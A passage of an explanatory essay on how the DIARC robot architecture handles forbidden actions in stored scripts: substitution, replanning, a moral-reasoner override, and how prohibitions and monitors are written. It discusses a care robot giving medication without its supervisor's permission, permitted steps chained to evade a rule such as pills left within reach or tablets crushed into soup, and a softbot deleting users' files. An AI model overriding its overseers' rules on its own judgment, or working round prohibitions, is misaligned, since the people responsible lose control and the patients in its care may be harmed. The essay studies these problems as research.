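# Forbidden actions in robot action scripts: substitution, replanning and moral override

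## How a robot executive runs a script and checks each action

Robots that work around people mostly follow stored procedures, in which a programmer or instructor has fixed the order of actions. To serve breakfast, a care robot goes to the kitchen, picks up a tray, goes to the bedroom and sets the tray down. The robot may also be capable of actions it must not take. For example, it can open the medicine cabinet but has no authority to hand out what is inside. A designer can list such prohibitions and have the robot's software check the list before every action.

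When a script calls for a forbidden action, the software can look for a permitted action that does the same job, ask a planning program for a different route to the goal, or abandon the task. It can also perform the forbidden action anyway, on the ground that abandoning the task would be morally worse. In *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), computer scientist Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University and psychologist Bertram Malle of Brown University combined all of these responses in one procedure for a robot architecture named DIARC. They describe the procedure in a single paragraph near the end of a short paper, and spend most of the rest arguing that robots in human societies need moral competence.

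That argument draws on a distinction by James Moor, a philosopher who wrote on machine ethics. *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz's companion chapter to the 2014 paper, applies it to robots. An "implicit ethical agent" has precautions built into its design, such as obstacle avoidance. An "explicit ethical agent" represents ethical information and reasons with it. Built-in precautions cover only the situations the designers thought of. Scheutz imagines a cat jumping onto a stationary vacuum-cleaning robot. When the robot starts up, the cat leaps off in fright and sprains its ankle, but the robot registers nothing. Scheutz and Malle present their changes to DIARC as first steps from implicit to explicit ethical agents.

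### The executive, its scripts and the planner

DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection and Cognition) is a scheme for building robot control software out of separate components, such as vision, speech, beliefs and movement, that run in parallel and exchange messages. One component, the executive, carries out tasks step by step. Scheutz and Malle call it the Action Manager, and later papers call it the Goal Manager. The software's own documentation, in Tufts HRI Lab's *Class GoalManagerImpl*, uses both names for it.

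*An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, a 2019 book chapter by Scheutz, Williams and colleagues, is the main source on how the executive works. The executive receives a goal, which is a state of the world that the robot should bring about. It then starts a process called the Action Interpreter, which picks an action from a database and manages its execution. Some actions are primitive, meaning that the robot performs them directly. Components offer these actions to the rest of the system; for instance, the vision component offers "find object" and the component that moves the arm offers "grasp object". Other entries in the database are action scripts, which are sequences that can contain primitive actions, other scripts, comparisons, conditional branches and loops.

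Every action has preconditions that must hold before it starts, operating conditions that must hold while it runs, and postconditions that must hold at the end for it to count as a success. For example, after a robot picks a cup off a table, the cup should be in its hand and no longer on the table. To check this, the Action Interpreter starts an "observer", a special primitive action that checks one kind of fact through the sensors. If no observer exists, the interpreter uses the robot's stored knowledge of the current state of the world.

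According to Scheutz and colleagues, once the interpreter has selected an action, it verifies that the action is not forbidden and would not put the system into a forbidden state. It then checks the preconditions, and if one fails, it cancels the action and reports the reason. Next, it starts monitors for the operating conditions. If the action is a script, the interpreter goes through a similar process for each sub-action; if the action is primitive, the robot performs it. Finally, the interpreter checks the postconditions.

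The robot executive runs two tests before each action. One checks whether the action's preconditions hold. If they don't, the action would not work, for example because the cup the robot is meant to grasp is out of reach. The other checks whether the action is prohibited, since the robot may be forbidden to do something it is able to do.

Unlike the executive, a task planner takes a description of the current state, a goal, and the available actions with their preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal. *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (Jackson, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an object in a closed cabinet, where the planner has to work out that the robot must move to the cabinet, open the door and grasp the object. A planner computes such a sequence when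 it is needed, instead of storing it in advance as a script does. This takes longer and requires an adequate description of the world, but it can produce a sequence nobody wrote down.

The vocabulary for rules comes from deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. An action or state is obligatory if the robot must perform the action or bring about the state, permitted if it may, and forbidden if it must not. Logicians usually write "O" for "it is obligatory that" and can define the other two terms from it. An action is forbidden when not doing it is obligatory, and permitted when it is not forbidden. A norm is a rule that makes an action or state obligatory, permitted or forbidden, often only in a stated context.

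The list in the 2014 procedure is much more limited than a set of norms. It contains only prohibitions, so it cannot express obligations, and any action not on it counts as permitted. If the robot has a duty to relieve pain, that duty must be represented elsewhere in the software, as the goal of a script or in the knowledge used by the component that does the moral reasoning.

### The robot, the patient and the unreachable supervisor

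Scheutz and Malle motivate their procedure with a story about Rob, an elder-care robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. Rob prepares food, makes sure the patient takes prescribed medicine, and alerts a remote health-care supervisor if the patient's condition gets worse. It is obligated to keep the patient's pain as low as possible and to get the supervisor's permission before giving any medication.

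After a very bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain. Rob notices the patient's expression and offers to help find a more comfortable position in bed, but the patient asks for pain medication instead. Rob tries twice to reach the supervisor and fails, perhaps because the wireless connection is down. Rob knows that the medication is appropriate and has no medical side effects. It can give the drug without permission, breaking the rule about consulting the supervisor, or withhold it and let the patient suffer needlessly.

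The formal version is short. Write P for "Rob has permission", D for "Rob administers the drug" and N for "the patient is in pain". The two obligations are:

- ¬P → O¬D (without permission, Rob ought not to administer the drug)
- N → OD (if the patient is in pain, Rob ought to administer the drug)

The facts are ¬P and N. Applying modus ponens twice gives O¬D and OD, but Rob cannot physically both administer the drug and not administer it. Scheutz and Malle point out that the two obligations are still logically consistent. A contradiction follows only with a further principle, such as that no one is ever obliged to do the impossible.

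They also use that principle, which they take from Kant as "ought implies can", to suggest a way out. Rob has a duty to obtain permission, but the duty lapses because the supervisor cannot be contacted. They write that Rob can then also drop the rule against giving medication without permission, and should record its reasoning so that it can justify itself to the supervisor later.

The last step is doubtful. Rob cannot get permission from a supervisor who is unreachable, but can still refrain from giving the drug. "Ought implies can" therefore removes the duty to ask and leaves the prohibition in place. Whoever wrote the rule may even have had in mind a robot alone with a patient and nobody available to check its judgment. The principle does show that the two obligations cannot both be binding at once, but it does not show which one should be dropped.

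Scheutz and Malle also ask what a human carer would do in Rob's place. They think the answer would depend on how severe the pain is, and possibly on the carer's empathy, willingness to ignore strict orders, and ability to justify the breach afterwards. They do not say what Rob should do. Their story does make giving the drug easier to justify, since they stipulate that it is harmless and that Rob knows this. In a real bedroom, a robot would be less certain that the drug was harmless.

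### The 2014 procedure

In the companion chapter, Scheutz considers simply blocking forbidden actions and concludes that small fixes to a robot's decision rule are not enough. Suppose a robot has a rule of the form "in situation S, do A", and the designer has it do A only when A is outside a set of impermissible actions. This stops A, but the robot may then stand still, which can also be wrong. The designer can add "no action" to the set and tell the robot to take the best permitted action instead. At some point, though, everything the robot could do, including nothing, is in the set. The rule then yields no action, so the robot does nothing, which the rule also forbids. Falling back on the action with the highest utility helps only if the utilities reflect how serious each violation is, and Scheutz adds that some principles, such as the one against killing, arguably should not enter such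 a calculation at all.

The 2014 paper's procedure, described below, is nonetheless a fairly small fix, though it leaves a place to add the larger one.

Each time the executive starts a script, it receives a set of impermissible actions, IA, which can differ from one run to the next. The executive checks each action in the script against IA recursively, so it also catches forbidden actions inside sub-scripts. When it finds one, it searches for an alternative that is not in IA. This search may involve the task planner, which can supply a complete alternative plan. If the executive finds no alternative action or plan, it consults a moral reasoner, if one is present, about whether an override is warranted. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, the executive performs the forbidden action. Otherwise the script fails.

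In pseudocode:

```
run(script, IA):                      # IA = actions forbidden for this script
    for each action A in script:
        if A is in IA:
            look for a permitted alternative, or ask the planner
              for a permitted plan
            if there is one:
                use it instead
            else if a moral reasoner is present
              and recommends an override:
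                keep A                # A also stays in IA
            else:
                stop; the script fails
        if A is a script:
            run(A, IA for A); if it fails, stop
        else:
            perform A
    the script succeeds

# throughout: record states, alternatives and proposed overrides
```

In the comment in the middle, Scheutz and Malle specify that the executive performs the action without removing it from the set of forbidden actions. An override therefore permits the action only once. If the same action comes up again ten minutes later, the executive has to go through the whole sequence again.

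The record on the last line is the execution trace. The executive uses the preconditions and postconditions of the actions to work out which states it has passed through. It stores these states together with the points where it generated alternatives and where the moral reasoner proposed overrides. A robot that has to explain a violation later would need such a record. Scheutz and Malle also describe a second extension, in which scripts name goal states and the executive checks them against a set of forbidden states.

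They do not discuss one consequence of the order of the steps. Because the moral reasoner comes last, it is never used when the executive has found a permitted alternative, however poor. The robot will therefore take a permitted action that does a tenth of the good over a forbidden action that does all of it, without comparing the two. This gives prohibitions a strong priority, and it makes the robot's behavior depend heavily on what the executive accepts as an alternative.

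### A medication script, step by step

Scheutz and Malle do not run the procedure on an example. A script for Rob could look like this (the steps are an illustration, not theirs):

1. Ask the patient how bad the pain is.
2. Ask the supervisor for permission, up to three times.
3. Fetch a tablet and a glass of water.
4. Treat the patient. This is a sub-script with two primitive actions: administer the tablet, then watch the patient for half an hour.
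5. Send the supervisor a report.

Step 1 is not on the list, so the robot performs it. Step 2 is not on the list either, but nobody answers. What happens next depends on how the programmer wrote the step. If its postcondition is "the robot has permission", the action fails and the script most likely ends there, as it would if the robot could not find the kitchen, before any moral question comes up. The dilemma arises in the software only if the script has the robot continue after three attempts whatever the result.

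Suppose that it does. The robot fetches the tablet and the water and reaches step 4. The prohibition in the story is conditional, since Rob must not give medication *without permission*, but IA is a plain set of actions with no conditions attached. A list drawn up before step 1 would have to forbid "administer the tablet" even if the supervisor later answered and agreed. The 2014 design can partly handle this, because each script can receive its own list when it starts. The treatment sub-script starts after the attempts to call, so its list can include "administer the tablet" only when permission is missing. Some component has to draw up that list at the right moment, and Scheutz and Malle do not say which.

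The robot is already at the bedside holding the tablet when the check finds "administer the tablet" in IA. An executive that checked the whole script first would have found the problem before step 1. The 2014 wording allows either reading, but in the architecture chapter the interpreter checks each action as it selects it. Jackson and colleagues make the general point that a robot has to plan ahead to make sure that what it does now will not require a forbidden action later.

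The executive then looks for an alternative action. Rob has already offered to help the patient into a more comfortable position, which is permitted and serves the same broad purpose. If the executive accepts this substitute, the robot rearranges the pillows and the script continues. The moral reasoner is not consulted, and the patient, who asked for something else, is still in pain. If the executive rejects the substitute, perhaps because the step has the postcondition "the pain has gone down" and rearranging the pillows is not known to achieve that, the planner can look for another way to reach the goal. It might try to get permission by telephone, but this is impossible if the telephone uses the same dead connection.

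The executive consults the moral reasoner only at this point. If the reasoner recommends an override, the robot administers the tablet and records the override in the trace. It then watches the patient for half an hour and proceeds to step 5, but it cannot send the report either, so the trace has to wait until the connection returns. "Administer the tablet" stays on the list of forbidden actions, so if the patient asks for a second tablet in the afternoon, the check stops the robot again.

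If the reasoner instead declines, or the robot has no reasoner, the script fails at step 4. The patient gets no tablet, and the robot neither watches the patient nor reaches step 5. Even if the connection came back a minute later, this script would not send the supervisor a message about the patient's severe pain. In Scheutz and Malle's account, the procedure stops when it fails. What the robot does after that may matter more to the patient than anything before it, and a programmer would have to write that part separately.

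### What the paper leaves open

If the search for an alternative succeeds, Scheutz and Malle write, "a permissible action is chosen". They do not say how the executive recognises an alternative, or which one it should choose if it finds several. They also set no limit on the search, though a planner can run for a long time on a hard problem and a patient in pain should not have to wait. In the companion chapter, Scheutz does list how to reach an ethically sound decision within a time limit among the open questions.

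The paper leaves more unspecified about the override. It gives only one example of a reason the moral reasoner might recommend it, that not performing the action "is morally more problematic than performing it". A rule would have to specify how the reasoner compares performing the action with not performing it, what information it needs about the situation, and what it does when that information is insufficient. The paper's paragraph describes the moral reasoner only as a component that the executive may consult. Scheutz's list of open questions includes "How to choose the best action among impermissible actions?", which is close to the question this component would have to answer.

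Scheutz and Malle do not evaluate the procedure in the paper. They report no run on a robot or in simulation, no timings, and no test of whether people would accept the robot's decisions. They call the work "our very first steps".

### What was proposed and what was built

The 2014 paragraph opens with the statement that Scheutz and Malle "have started to modify" the component, so it describes work in progress, even though most of it is in the present tense (the Action Manager checks, searches, consults, performs). In the companion chapter, Scheutz writes that his group had most recently begun work on a way for DIARC's execution component to spot conflicts, in order to prevent impermissible actions and states. He cites a paper in preparation for the details. This work covers the part of the procedure that blocks actions, and he does not mention overrides there.

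The US Department of Defense funded the larger programme through the Office of Naval Research, which in 2014 backed a five-university project on moral competence in robots with DIARC as its framework. On the project's web page, Scheutz's group, the Tufts HRI Lab, promised that the work would end with demonstrations of robots acting ethically "amid shifting conditions, conflicting goals, and competing values".

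*Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) comes closest to an implemented override. It presents what its abstract calls "a first attempt" at an execution system for social robots. The system can detect some norm violations, consult an ethical reasoner about what to do in a moral dilemma, and keep execution traces from which the robot can produce justifications. The paper defines a dilemma as a situation in which every action leads to a norm violation, so the reasoner goes beyond blocking actions, because any advice it gives there is to violate a norm. However, the abstract describes using the reasoner in a narrower set of cases than the 2014 procedure does. In 2014, the executive consults it whenever there is no permitted alternative, and one possible answer is to let the script fail.

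The 2019 architecture chapter keeps the check but omits most of the steps that followed it. Scheutz and colleagues write that the interpreter verifies that an action is not forbidden and does not lead to a forbidden state, but they do not say what happens when an action fails this check. They describe no search for substitutes, no moral reasoner and no override. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the architecture lacks these steps, because the chapter is an overview and explicitly leaves the planning and inference components, which could well include a moral reasoner, to another publication. Still, the chapter goes through the conditions for executing an action one by one, so it would be odd not to mention that the executive sometimes performs forbidden actions.

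Jackson and colleagues are blunter, calling the Goal Manager's moral reasoning before their changes "rudimentary". They worked at the Colorado School of Mines, and one of them, Tom Williams, had also co-written the architecture chapter. Once the Goal Manager had its list of prohibitions, it "would never take a forbidden action", or one known to lead directly to a forbidden state, regardless of context. For this description they cite the 2015 paper, whose abstract describes the robot consulting an ethical reasoner about dilemmas.

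The words "if present" most likely explain how both accounts can be right. On a robot with no moral reasoner connected, an executive built to the 2014 design never takes a forbidden action. It looks for an alternative and fails if it finds none. Jackson and colleagues may have been describing that configuration. Alternatively, the 2015 system may have had a link to the reasoner that was missing from the version of DIARC other laboratories used, or Jackson and colleagues may have simplified a more complicated paper to fit one sentence. In each case, a robot running the DIARC they describe would have left Rob's patient without the tablet.

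Their own contribution was a planner that takes norms into account. It concerns another branch of the procedure, in which the planner supplies a new plan and the executive carries it out. In their validation, the system computed courses of action but did not execute them, and the first item on their list of future work was turning the planner's output into scripts that DIARC could run. The planning branch was therefore also incomplete in that system, seven years after the original paper.

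The current software documentation points the same way. It is undated, but it refers to a middleware (the layer that connects the components) named TRADE, which Scheutz (2025), in *The TRADE Middleware for Advanced Robotic Architectures*, describes, whereas the chapter of 2019 and the paper of 2021 both name an older one, ADE. It therefore covers later code than either of them. According to the Tufts HRI Lab, the Goal Manager "verifies that all goals and actions are acceptable", and can plan when a planner is connected. Its published methods let other components submit, suspend, resume and cancel goals and ask why a goal failed. None of them refers to a moral reasoner or to overriding a prohibition. (The word "Overrides" does occur on the page, but only in the programmer's sense of one piece of Java code replacing another.)

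Tufts HRI Lab's *Class ActionConstraints* includes methods for adding a forbidden action, an allowed action or a forbidden state, and for verifying a goal, which returns a justification. Another method filters a set of actions from the database by the constraints. If the interpreter applies that filter before selecting an action, the executive gets a modest form of substitution without a separate mechanism. Where the database holds two ways to reach a goal and one is forbidden, only the other would remain to choose from. Another class, *Class NormCheckingActionContext*, appears from its name to add a norm check to the ordinary record of an action in progress.

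An override may exist somewhere in DIARC, because documentation of this kind usually leaves out private code, and a moral reasoner could be a separate component that a laboratory connects when it needs one. The later papers and the documentation do show that DIARC checks for forbidden actions and has some means of avoiding them.

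## What can be forbidden: actions, contexts and outcomes

Scheutz and Malle do not specify what the entries look like in IA, the set of forbidden actions in the 2014 procedure. Their form matters because an action can pass the check against a badly written list and still be one the designer wanted to prevent.

### Three forms of entry

An action in a script has a name and usually some arguments, which are the things and people it involves. In the formal version of the bedside story, Scheutz and Malle write administer(R, H, M), meaning that robot R gives medication M to human H. A designer can write a prohibition on this action as:

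- an action type, which fixes only the name (the robot must not administer anything to anyone)
- an action with particular arguments (the robot must not administer morphine to this patient)
- an action in a context, of the form "in context C, x is forbidden" (when the robot has no permission, it must not administer medication)

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes a simulated DIARC robot in a scene with a mug, two notebooks, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. The robot can get objects or destroy them, but "destroy" is forbidden as a type of action. When a person says "Destroy the mug", the robot refuses and explains that destroying is a forbidden action. It would also refuse to destroy the notebooks or any object brought in later. This rule is too broad if the robot is also supposed to break up cardboard boxes for recycling. The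 rule also applies only to actions named "destroy", so it would not stop the robot from releasing the mug over a stone floor.

The robot may generally get objects in this scene, but it must not get the fragile vase. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) describes a robot that stores such exceptions in a database as action-object pairs and checks it before acting. For example, the robot may be allowed to handle everything Blake owns except Blake's favorite pencil. An entry like this is precise but does not generalise, so the robot will pick up a second fragile vase if somebody puts one on the shelf.

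*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives a full definition of prohibitions that depend on context. In its example, three robots work in a building with six offices, and no robot may move into an office that another robot occupies. The rule has a condition (robot R1 is in office L2) and a forbidden action (robot R2 moves from L1 to L2), where R1 and R2 can be any robots and L1 and L2 any offices. At each moment, the software fills in the condition from the current state. If there are robots in offices a, d and e, moving into any of these three is forbidden. A robot's action breaks the rule if some choice of R2 and L1 makes the forbidden action match it.

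The same method could produce the list for Rob's treatment sub-script. But a script receives its list when it starts, so the list would be out of date if the supervisor withdrew permission while the script was running.

Some prohibitions also need an end. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, write a prohibition as a condition, a forbidden state of affairs and a deadline. Once the condition becomes true, the prohibition stays in force until the deadline, even if the condition stops holding before then. This suits medication, where the condition could be that the patient has just had a tablet, the forbidden state that the patient takes another, and the deadline six hours after the first.

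The robot also has to work out which context it is in and what applies there. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, propose a way to represent norms that a robot learns from uncertain evidence. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) follows this approach with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Each norm has two numbers between 0 and 1. The lower one measures how strongly the evidence supports the norm, and the upper one measures how strong that support could become with further evidence. A wide gap between them means the robot knows little about the norm. In each new context, Pepper asks its human partner which of its actions are obligatory, forbidden or permissible.

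This still assumes that the robot can tell one context from another. Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, argue that people and machines may need to negotiate what counts as a normative context. A patient's bedroom at four in the morning could be a place to keep quiet or the scene of an emergency, and a robot that mistakes one for the other will apply the wrong prohibitions, even if they are well written. Jackson and Williams left context-dependent norms to future work, which included the norm-aware planner of the following year.

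### Pills within reach and tablets in soup

Suppose the list forbids Rob to administer medication without permission. Rob fetches the pills and a glass of water, puts them on the bedside table within the patient's reach, and leaves. The patient takes the pills. Rob gave the patient access to the medication through the action "put down", which is not on the list. The executive might even find this action when it searches for a permitted alternative to "administer".

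The rule exists so that a supervisor approves the drug before the patient takes it, and leaving the pills on a table defeats that purpose just as handing them over with a spoon would. People could still disagree about whether the robot broke the rule, because the patient decided to take the pills, and a carer who leaves them on a table gives the patient more choice than one who hands them over.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) distinguishes ordinary norms, which it calls regulative, from constitutive norms, which have the form "in context Y, A counts as B". The designer could add a constitutive norm that, when a patient has asked for pills, leaving them within reach counts as administering them. The check would then catch this case, but not a robot that leaves the medicine cabinet unlocked, gives the pills to a visitor or tells the patient where the key is.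 The designer would have to anticipate each of these cases and write a separate rule for it.

Briggs makes the same point in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, using a deliberately trivial morality. A robot stands in a room with towers of soda cans, and its only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else, so the robot refuses when the operator says "knock down the red tower". The operator then steers it to face the red tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives into the cans.

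In Briggs's example, turning and driving straight are both usually harmless, and only the combination is forbidden. A care robot could carry out a forbidden combination without anyone trying to trick it. For example, it might be allowed to fetch a tablet, crush it for a patient who has trouble swallowing, stir something into soup, and serve the soup. If it does all of these in a row, it has drugged someone without their knowledge.

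The recursive check in the 2014 procedure does not solve this. It would catch a script named "medicate covertly" if that name were on the list, but a sequence that a planner has just computed has no name to look up. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) offers a partial remedy by allowing the context of a prohibition to be a larger task. In its example, a norm forbids being in London during a journey from Aberdeen to Paris. A designer could similarly forbid crushing a tablet as part of preparing a meal. This works if the crushing and the cooking belong to one task, but not if the robot crushes the tablet at ten under one script and makes the soup at noon under another.

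### Forbidding the result

The pills on the table, the unlocked cabinet and the soup could each lead to the same state, in which the patient has taken a drug the supervisor did not approve. Scheutz and Malle's second proposed extension is to forbid that state itself, because it is often easier to specify an impermissible state than every action that could lead to it.

Their example, "keep the patient hydrated", is really a duty, and the corresponding forbidden state is a dehydrated patient. Their executive checks a state when a script names it as a goal, but no script would have dehydration as a goal. A patient becomes dehydrated because nobody does anything. To prevent this, the robot also needs a goal of offering water, or a monitor that detects when the patient has not drunk for some time.

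A forbidden state can also be too broad. The patient might get out of bed and take the pills, or a daughter might hand them over. If the prohibition covers only states the robot causes, the software has to represent who caused them. In their fragile vase example, Jackson and Williams avoid this problem by forbidding the state did(self, get(object3)), in which the robot itself has got the vase. But this is hardly more than an action entry in another notation, and the robot could knock the vase off the shelf with its elbow without entering that state.

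To check for forbidden states, the executive has to determine whether a planned state, combined with everything else the robot knows, implies any of them. For example, a script's goal may be "the patient has taken the tablet from compartment 3", and the forbidden state "the patient has taken an opioid without permission". The wording differs, so the goal is not on the list of forbidden states. But the robot may know that compartment 3 contains oxycodone, that oxycodone is an opioid and that nobody has given permission, and together with these facts the goal implies the forbidden state. Scheutz and Malle call detecting such implications "a much more difficult problem" than checking a list.

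A robot can pass through a forbidden state on the way to a harmless goal, so checking the goal alone is not enough. Jackson and Williams therefore count a course of action as permissible only if none of its steps requires a forbidden action or state. Their robot checks this by simulating the steps before acting.

### Reasoning that may not end

Scheutz and Malle note that the test for implication may never finish. If the planned state implies a forbidden one, a program that tries proofs in a systematic order will eventually find a proof. If it does not, the program may search forever without being able to conclude this.

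A robot may have the rules that every hour is followed by another hour, and that a comfortable patient stays comfortable in the next hour if nothing happens. Asked whether the patient will ever be in distress, a simple reasoning program derives that the patient is comfortable in one hour after another, and keeps checking forever without reaching an answer. A cleverer program would detect the pattern, but no program can answer all questions of this kind in first-order logic, where rules can use "every" and "some" to refer to objects.

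The executive therefore needs a limit on time or on the number of steps, and it can return three verdicts. It returns "yes" if it finds a proof that a forbidden state follows. It returns "no" if it shows that none follows, for example by describing a possible situation in which the planned state holds and no forbidden state does. It returns "unknown" if it reaches the limit first. An "unknown" verdict depends on the computer as well as the action, since a faster machine might have found the proof in time.

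Scheutz and Malle write that it is not clear how best to set the limit, and cite the paper by Alechina and colleagues as a recent attempt at a solution. That paper is mainly about a different problem, that a monitor cannot observe everything, but it does restrict its rules to combinations of a finite number of true-or-false facts. Reasoning about these always ends, but it can take very long because each additional fact doubles the number of possible situations, and thirty facts allow more than a billion.

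### Weld and Etzioni's planner

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a planner that shows what a designer can achieve by restricting the rules even more. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. The paper's main example is a "softbot", a program that carries out tasks on a computer. When told to bring disk use below 90 percent, it deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

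To prevent this, Weld and Etzioni define a constraint, dont-disturb(C), which forbids the agent to make a condition C false. Let W₀ be the initial state of the world and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action in a plan. The plan satisfies the constraint if the following is true for every j and every way of filling in the variables in C:

- if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ

For the softbot, C is "f is on the backup tape or f is still a file", where f is any file. Deleting a file that is not on the tape makes C false.

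The agent only has to avoid new violations. If C requires a user's files to be protected from other readers, and one of them is already readable at the start, the agent may leave it that way. Weld and Etzioni also assume that nothing changes unless the agent acts, so an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, and these constraints can never conflict with each other. A robot whose only rules had this form could not end up where even doing nothing is forbidden, the situation that the simple decision rules in Scheutz's chapter could not handle. But a constraint of this form against pain would not help Rob's patient, who is already in pain in W₀, because it would not require the robot to relieve existing pain.

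Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. If an effect threatens a constraint, the planner can respond in four ways:

- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the planner can add the action.
- Confront: the effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner makes sure that this condition is false when the agent acts.
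- Evade: the planner arranges for the constraint to hold in spite of the effect.
- Refuse: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the softbot considers deleting the file paper.tex. It cannot disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start, or confront it, because deletion always removes the file. It can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first, or refuse. If there is no other way to free the disk space, Weld and Etzioni want the softbot to refuse the user's request, since dont-disturb constraints take priority over orders. They also define a weaker constraint, restore(C), which requires only that C hold again when the plan is finished. For example, an agent with this constraint recompresses files after reading them. If a restore constraint conflicts with the user's goal, the goal takes priority.

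The planner can quickly compare each effect with a constraint because Weld and Etzioni ban general rules from which it would have to draw conclusions. Instead, the description of an action must list everything the action changes. If a robot moves block A off block B, the description must list the fact that B now has nothing on it. The check on each action ends, although Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that the search for a plan may go on forever.

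This approach depends on someone writing the harmful effects into the action descriptions. For Briggs's robot, the description of "go straight" would need the effect "if a tower is directly ahead, it falls over". The planner could then confront this effect by turning the robot first, so that the tower is no longer directly ahead. "Put down the pills" is harder to describe, because the harm comes from what the patient does afterwards. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the only cause of change, so their descriptions cannot include a patient's decision. They also assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, and that every action has fully predictable effects. They present these assumptions as a starting point and ask at the end how to weaken them.

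Weld and Etzioni consider extending the constraints to other people, so that the agent would try to stop a particular person from violating them. A care robot with such a constraint would have to keep the patient from reaching for the pills. They expect that users would find this "extremely annoying". They add that an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

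### What the robot can see and whom it can believe

In a real home, the robot lacks most of the information that Weld and Etzioni assume. Briggs argues that even the soda-can robot would be hard to make reliable. A rule that driving into a tower knocks it over doesn't cover cases where the red tower is hidden behind another one or a neighboring tower falls onto it. If the robot can also throw things, move towers and repaint them, the programmer needs many more rules, and the robot would have to consider an enormous number of possible consequences before each movement. Briggs treats this as a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of identifying the relevant consequences of an action without examining all of them.

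The robot also depends on what people tell it. In Briggs's story, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is broken and the red tower is really green. The designers then make the robot trust its own camera over the operator. The operator next claims that the former owner has given the tower away, which the camera cannot check. The designers then make the robot stop believing anyone who has given a forbidden order. This stops the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest user who only mixed up two towers. Briggs concludes that the robot must find out whether the operator knows the rule, knows what the command will do, and still wants it done. It could start by pointing out that going straight would knock over the red tower. Rob would face the same difficulty if the patient said the supervisor had agreed to the tablets the day before.

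Alechina and colleagues study the limits of observation more formally. In their model, a monitor can check only certain conditions in each state. In their example, the speed limit on a stretch of road is 60 miles per hour, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. If a car passes at 80, the monitor reports a violation. If it passes at 60 or 70, the monitor returns "undefined" because it cannot tell whether the car is over the limit.

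Alechina and colleagues replace the rule with one the monitor can check completely. The new rule forbids only speeds above 70. Every violation the monitor reports is then a real violation of the original limit, but the monitor misses cars going at 70. For any rule of the kind they study, they show how to construct the replacement that misses the fewest violations. The computation can take exponential time, and they prove that the problem itself is hard, so a much faster general method is unlikely.

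Criado and Such keep the rules as they are and have the monitor reconstruct the moves it did not observe. In their building, cameras cover only some of the corridors. Suppose the robots start in offices a, d and e, and one camera records the first robot going from a to b. A moment later, another camera records the third robot, which started in e, leaving a. The third robot must have moved from e to a in between, and a was occupied when it set off. The second robot could only have gone from d to a or to e. Both were occupied, so it broke the rule either way.

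In simulations of buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, with cameras in 40 percent of the corridors, a monitor that used only observed actions detected 31 percent of the violations. With a fast, approximate form of reconstruction, the monitor identified 40 percent, and for another 12 percent it detected that a robot had broken the rule but could not determine which action broke it. These robots moved at random, and the monitor had a complete list of the robots and their possible actions. A care robot could use similar reasoning when a tablet is missing from its packet, but it would need information about everyone who might have taken the tablet and what they might have done with it.

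With incomplete observations, the monitor can sometimes prove that somebody has broken a prohibition, but it can rule out a violation only if it has a record of every action. A robot that must confirm the patient has not already had a tablet today before giving one therefore needs a complete record.

### What to do when the answer is "unknown"

The 2014 procedure has no branch for an uncertain verdict, so a designer has to choose one. The executive could treat "unknown" as permitted. Alechina and colleagues reasonably do something similar when they weaken the speed limit, because their monitor is meant to punish violations and they do not want it to punish anyone unfairly. But when a robot checks its own actions in advance, missing a violation may lead to someone being harmed, whereas a false alarm may only delay the robot.

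The robot could therefore treat "unknown" as forbidden. In the speed limit example, this means replacing the limit with a stricter rule that covers every case that might be a violation. Because the camera cannot distinguish 60 from 70, the stricter rule forbids both. It also forbids 80, so no car may use the road at all. Likewise, a robot that cannot tell two white tablets apart would have to withhold both, including the one the patient should take every morning. How much this policy restricts the robot depends on how well the robot can see, and in a cluttered home it could stop the robot from doing much of its work.

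Asking a person is often better, and Jackson and Williams suggest requiring confirmation where a wrong assumption could have serious consequences. But Rob's supervisor is unreachable, and the way a robot asks can affect people's moral judgments. Jackson and Williams showed 80 people one of two videos in which an office worker tells a Pepper robot to steal a cash box. In one video the robot asks which cash box the worker means, and in the other it refuses. People who saw the robot ask rated the theft as more permissible than those who saw it refuse. The study used a single scripted scene, and "Which one?" implies more willingness than "Am I allowed to do this?". The result is still a reason to have the robot check permissibility before it asks about details.

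The robot could also start the sequence and respond to problems as they arise. In DIARC as Jackson and Williams describe it, a robot that encounters an unforeseen forbidden action or state partway through a sequence stops following it. This is reasonable if stopping is safe, but less so if the robot is lifting a patient out of bed or if nobody can undo the forbidden state.

A designer could make this choice differently for different entries. Weld and Etzioni distinguish constraints that override the user's goals from constraints that give way to them, and a similar distinction could apply to uncertainty. For example, the robot might go ahead when it is unsure whether it will leave a drawer open, but hold back when it is unsure whether a drug is safe. If it then found no alternative to the drug, the moral reasoner would have to weigh the patient's certain pain against a possible violation.

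## Finding a permitted substitute or a new plan

Scheutz and Malle do not define what counts as a permitted alternative to a forbidden action, but the preconditions and postconditions that DIARC stores for its actions are enough for a working definition.

### When one action can stand in for another

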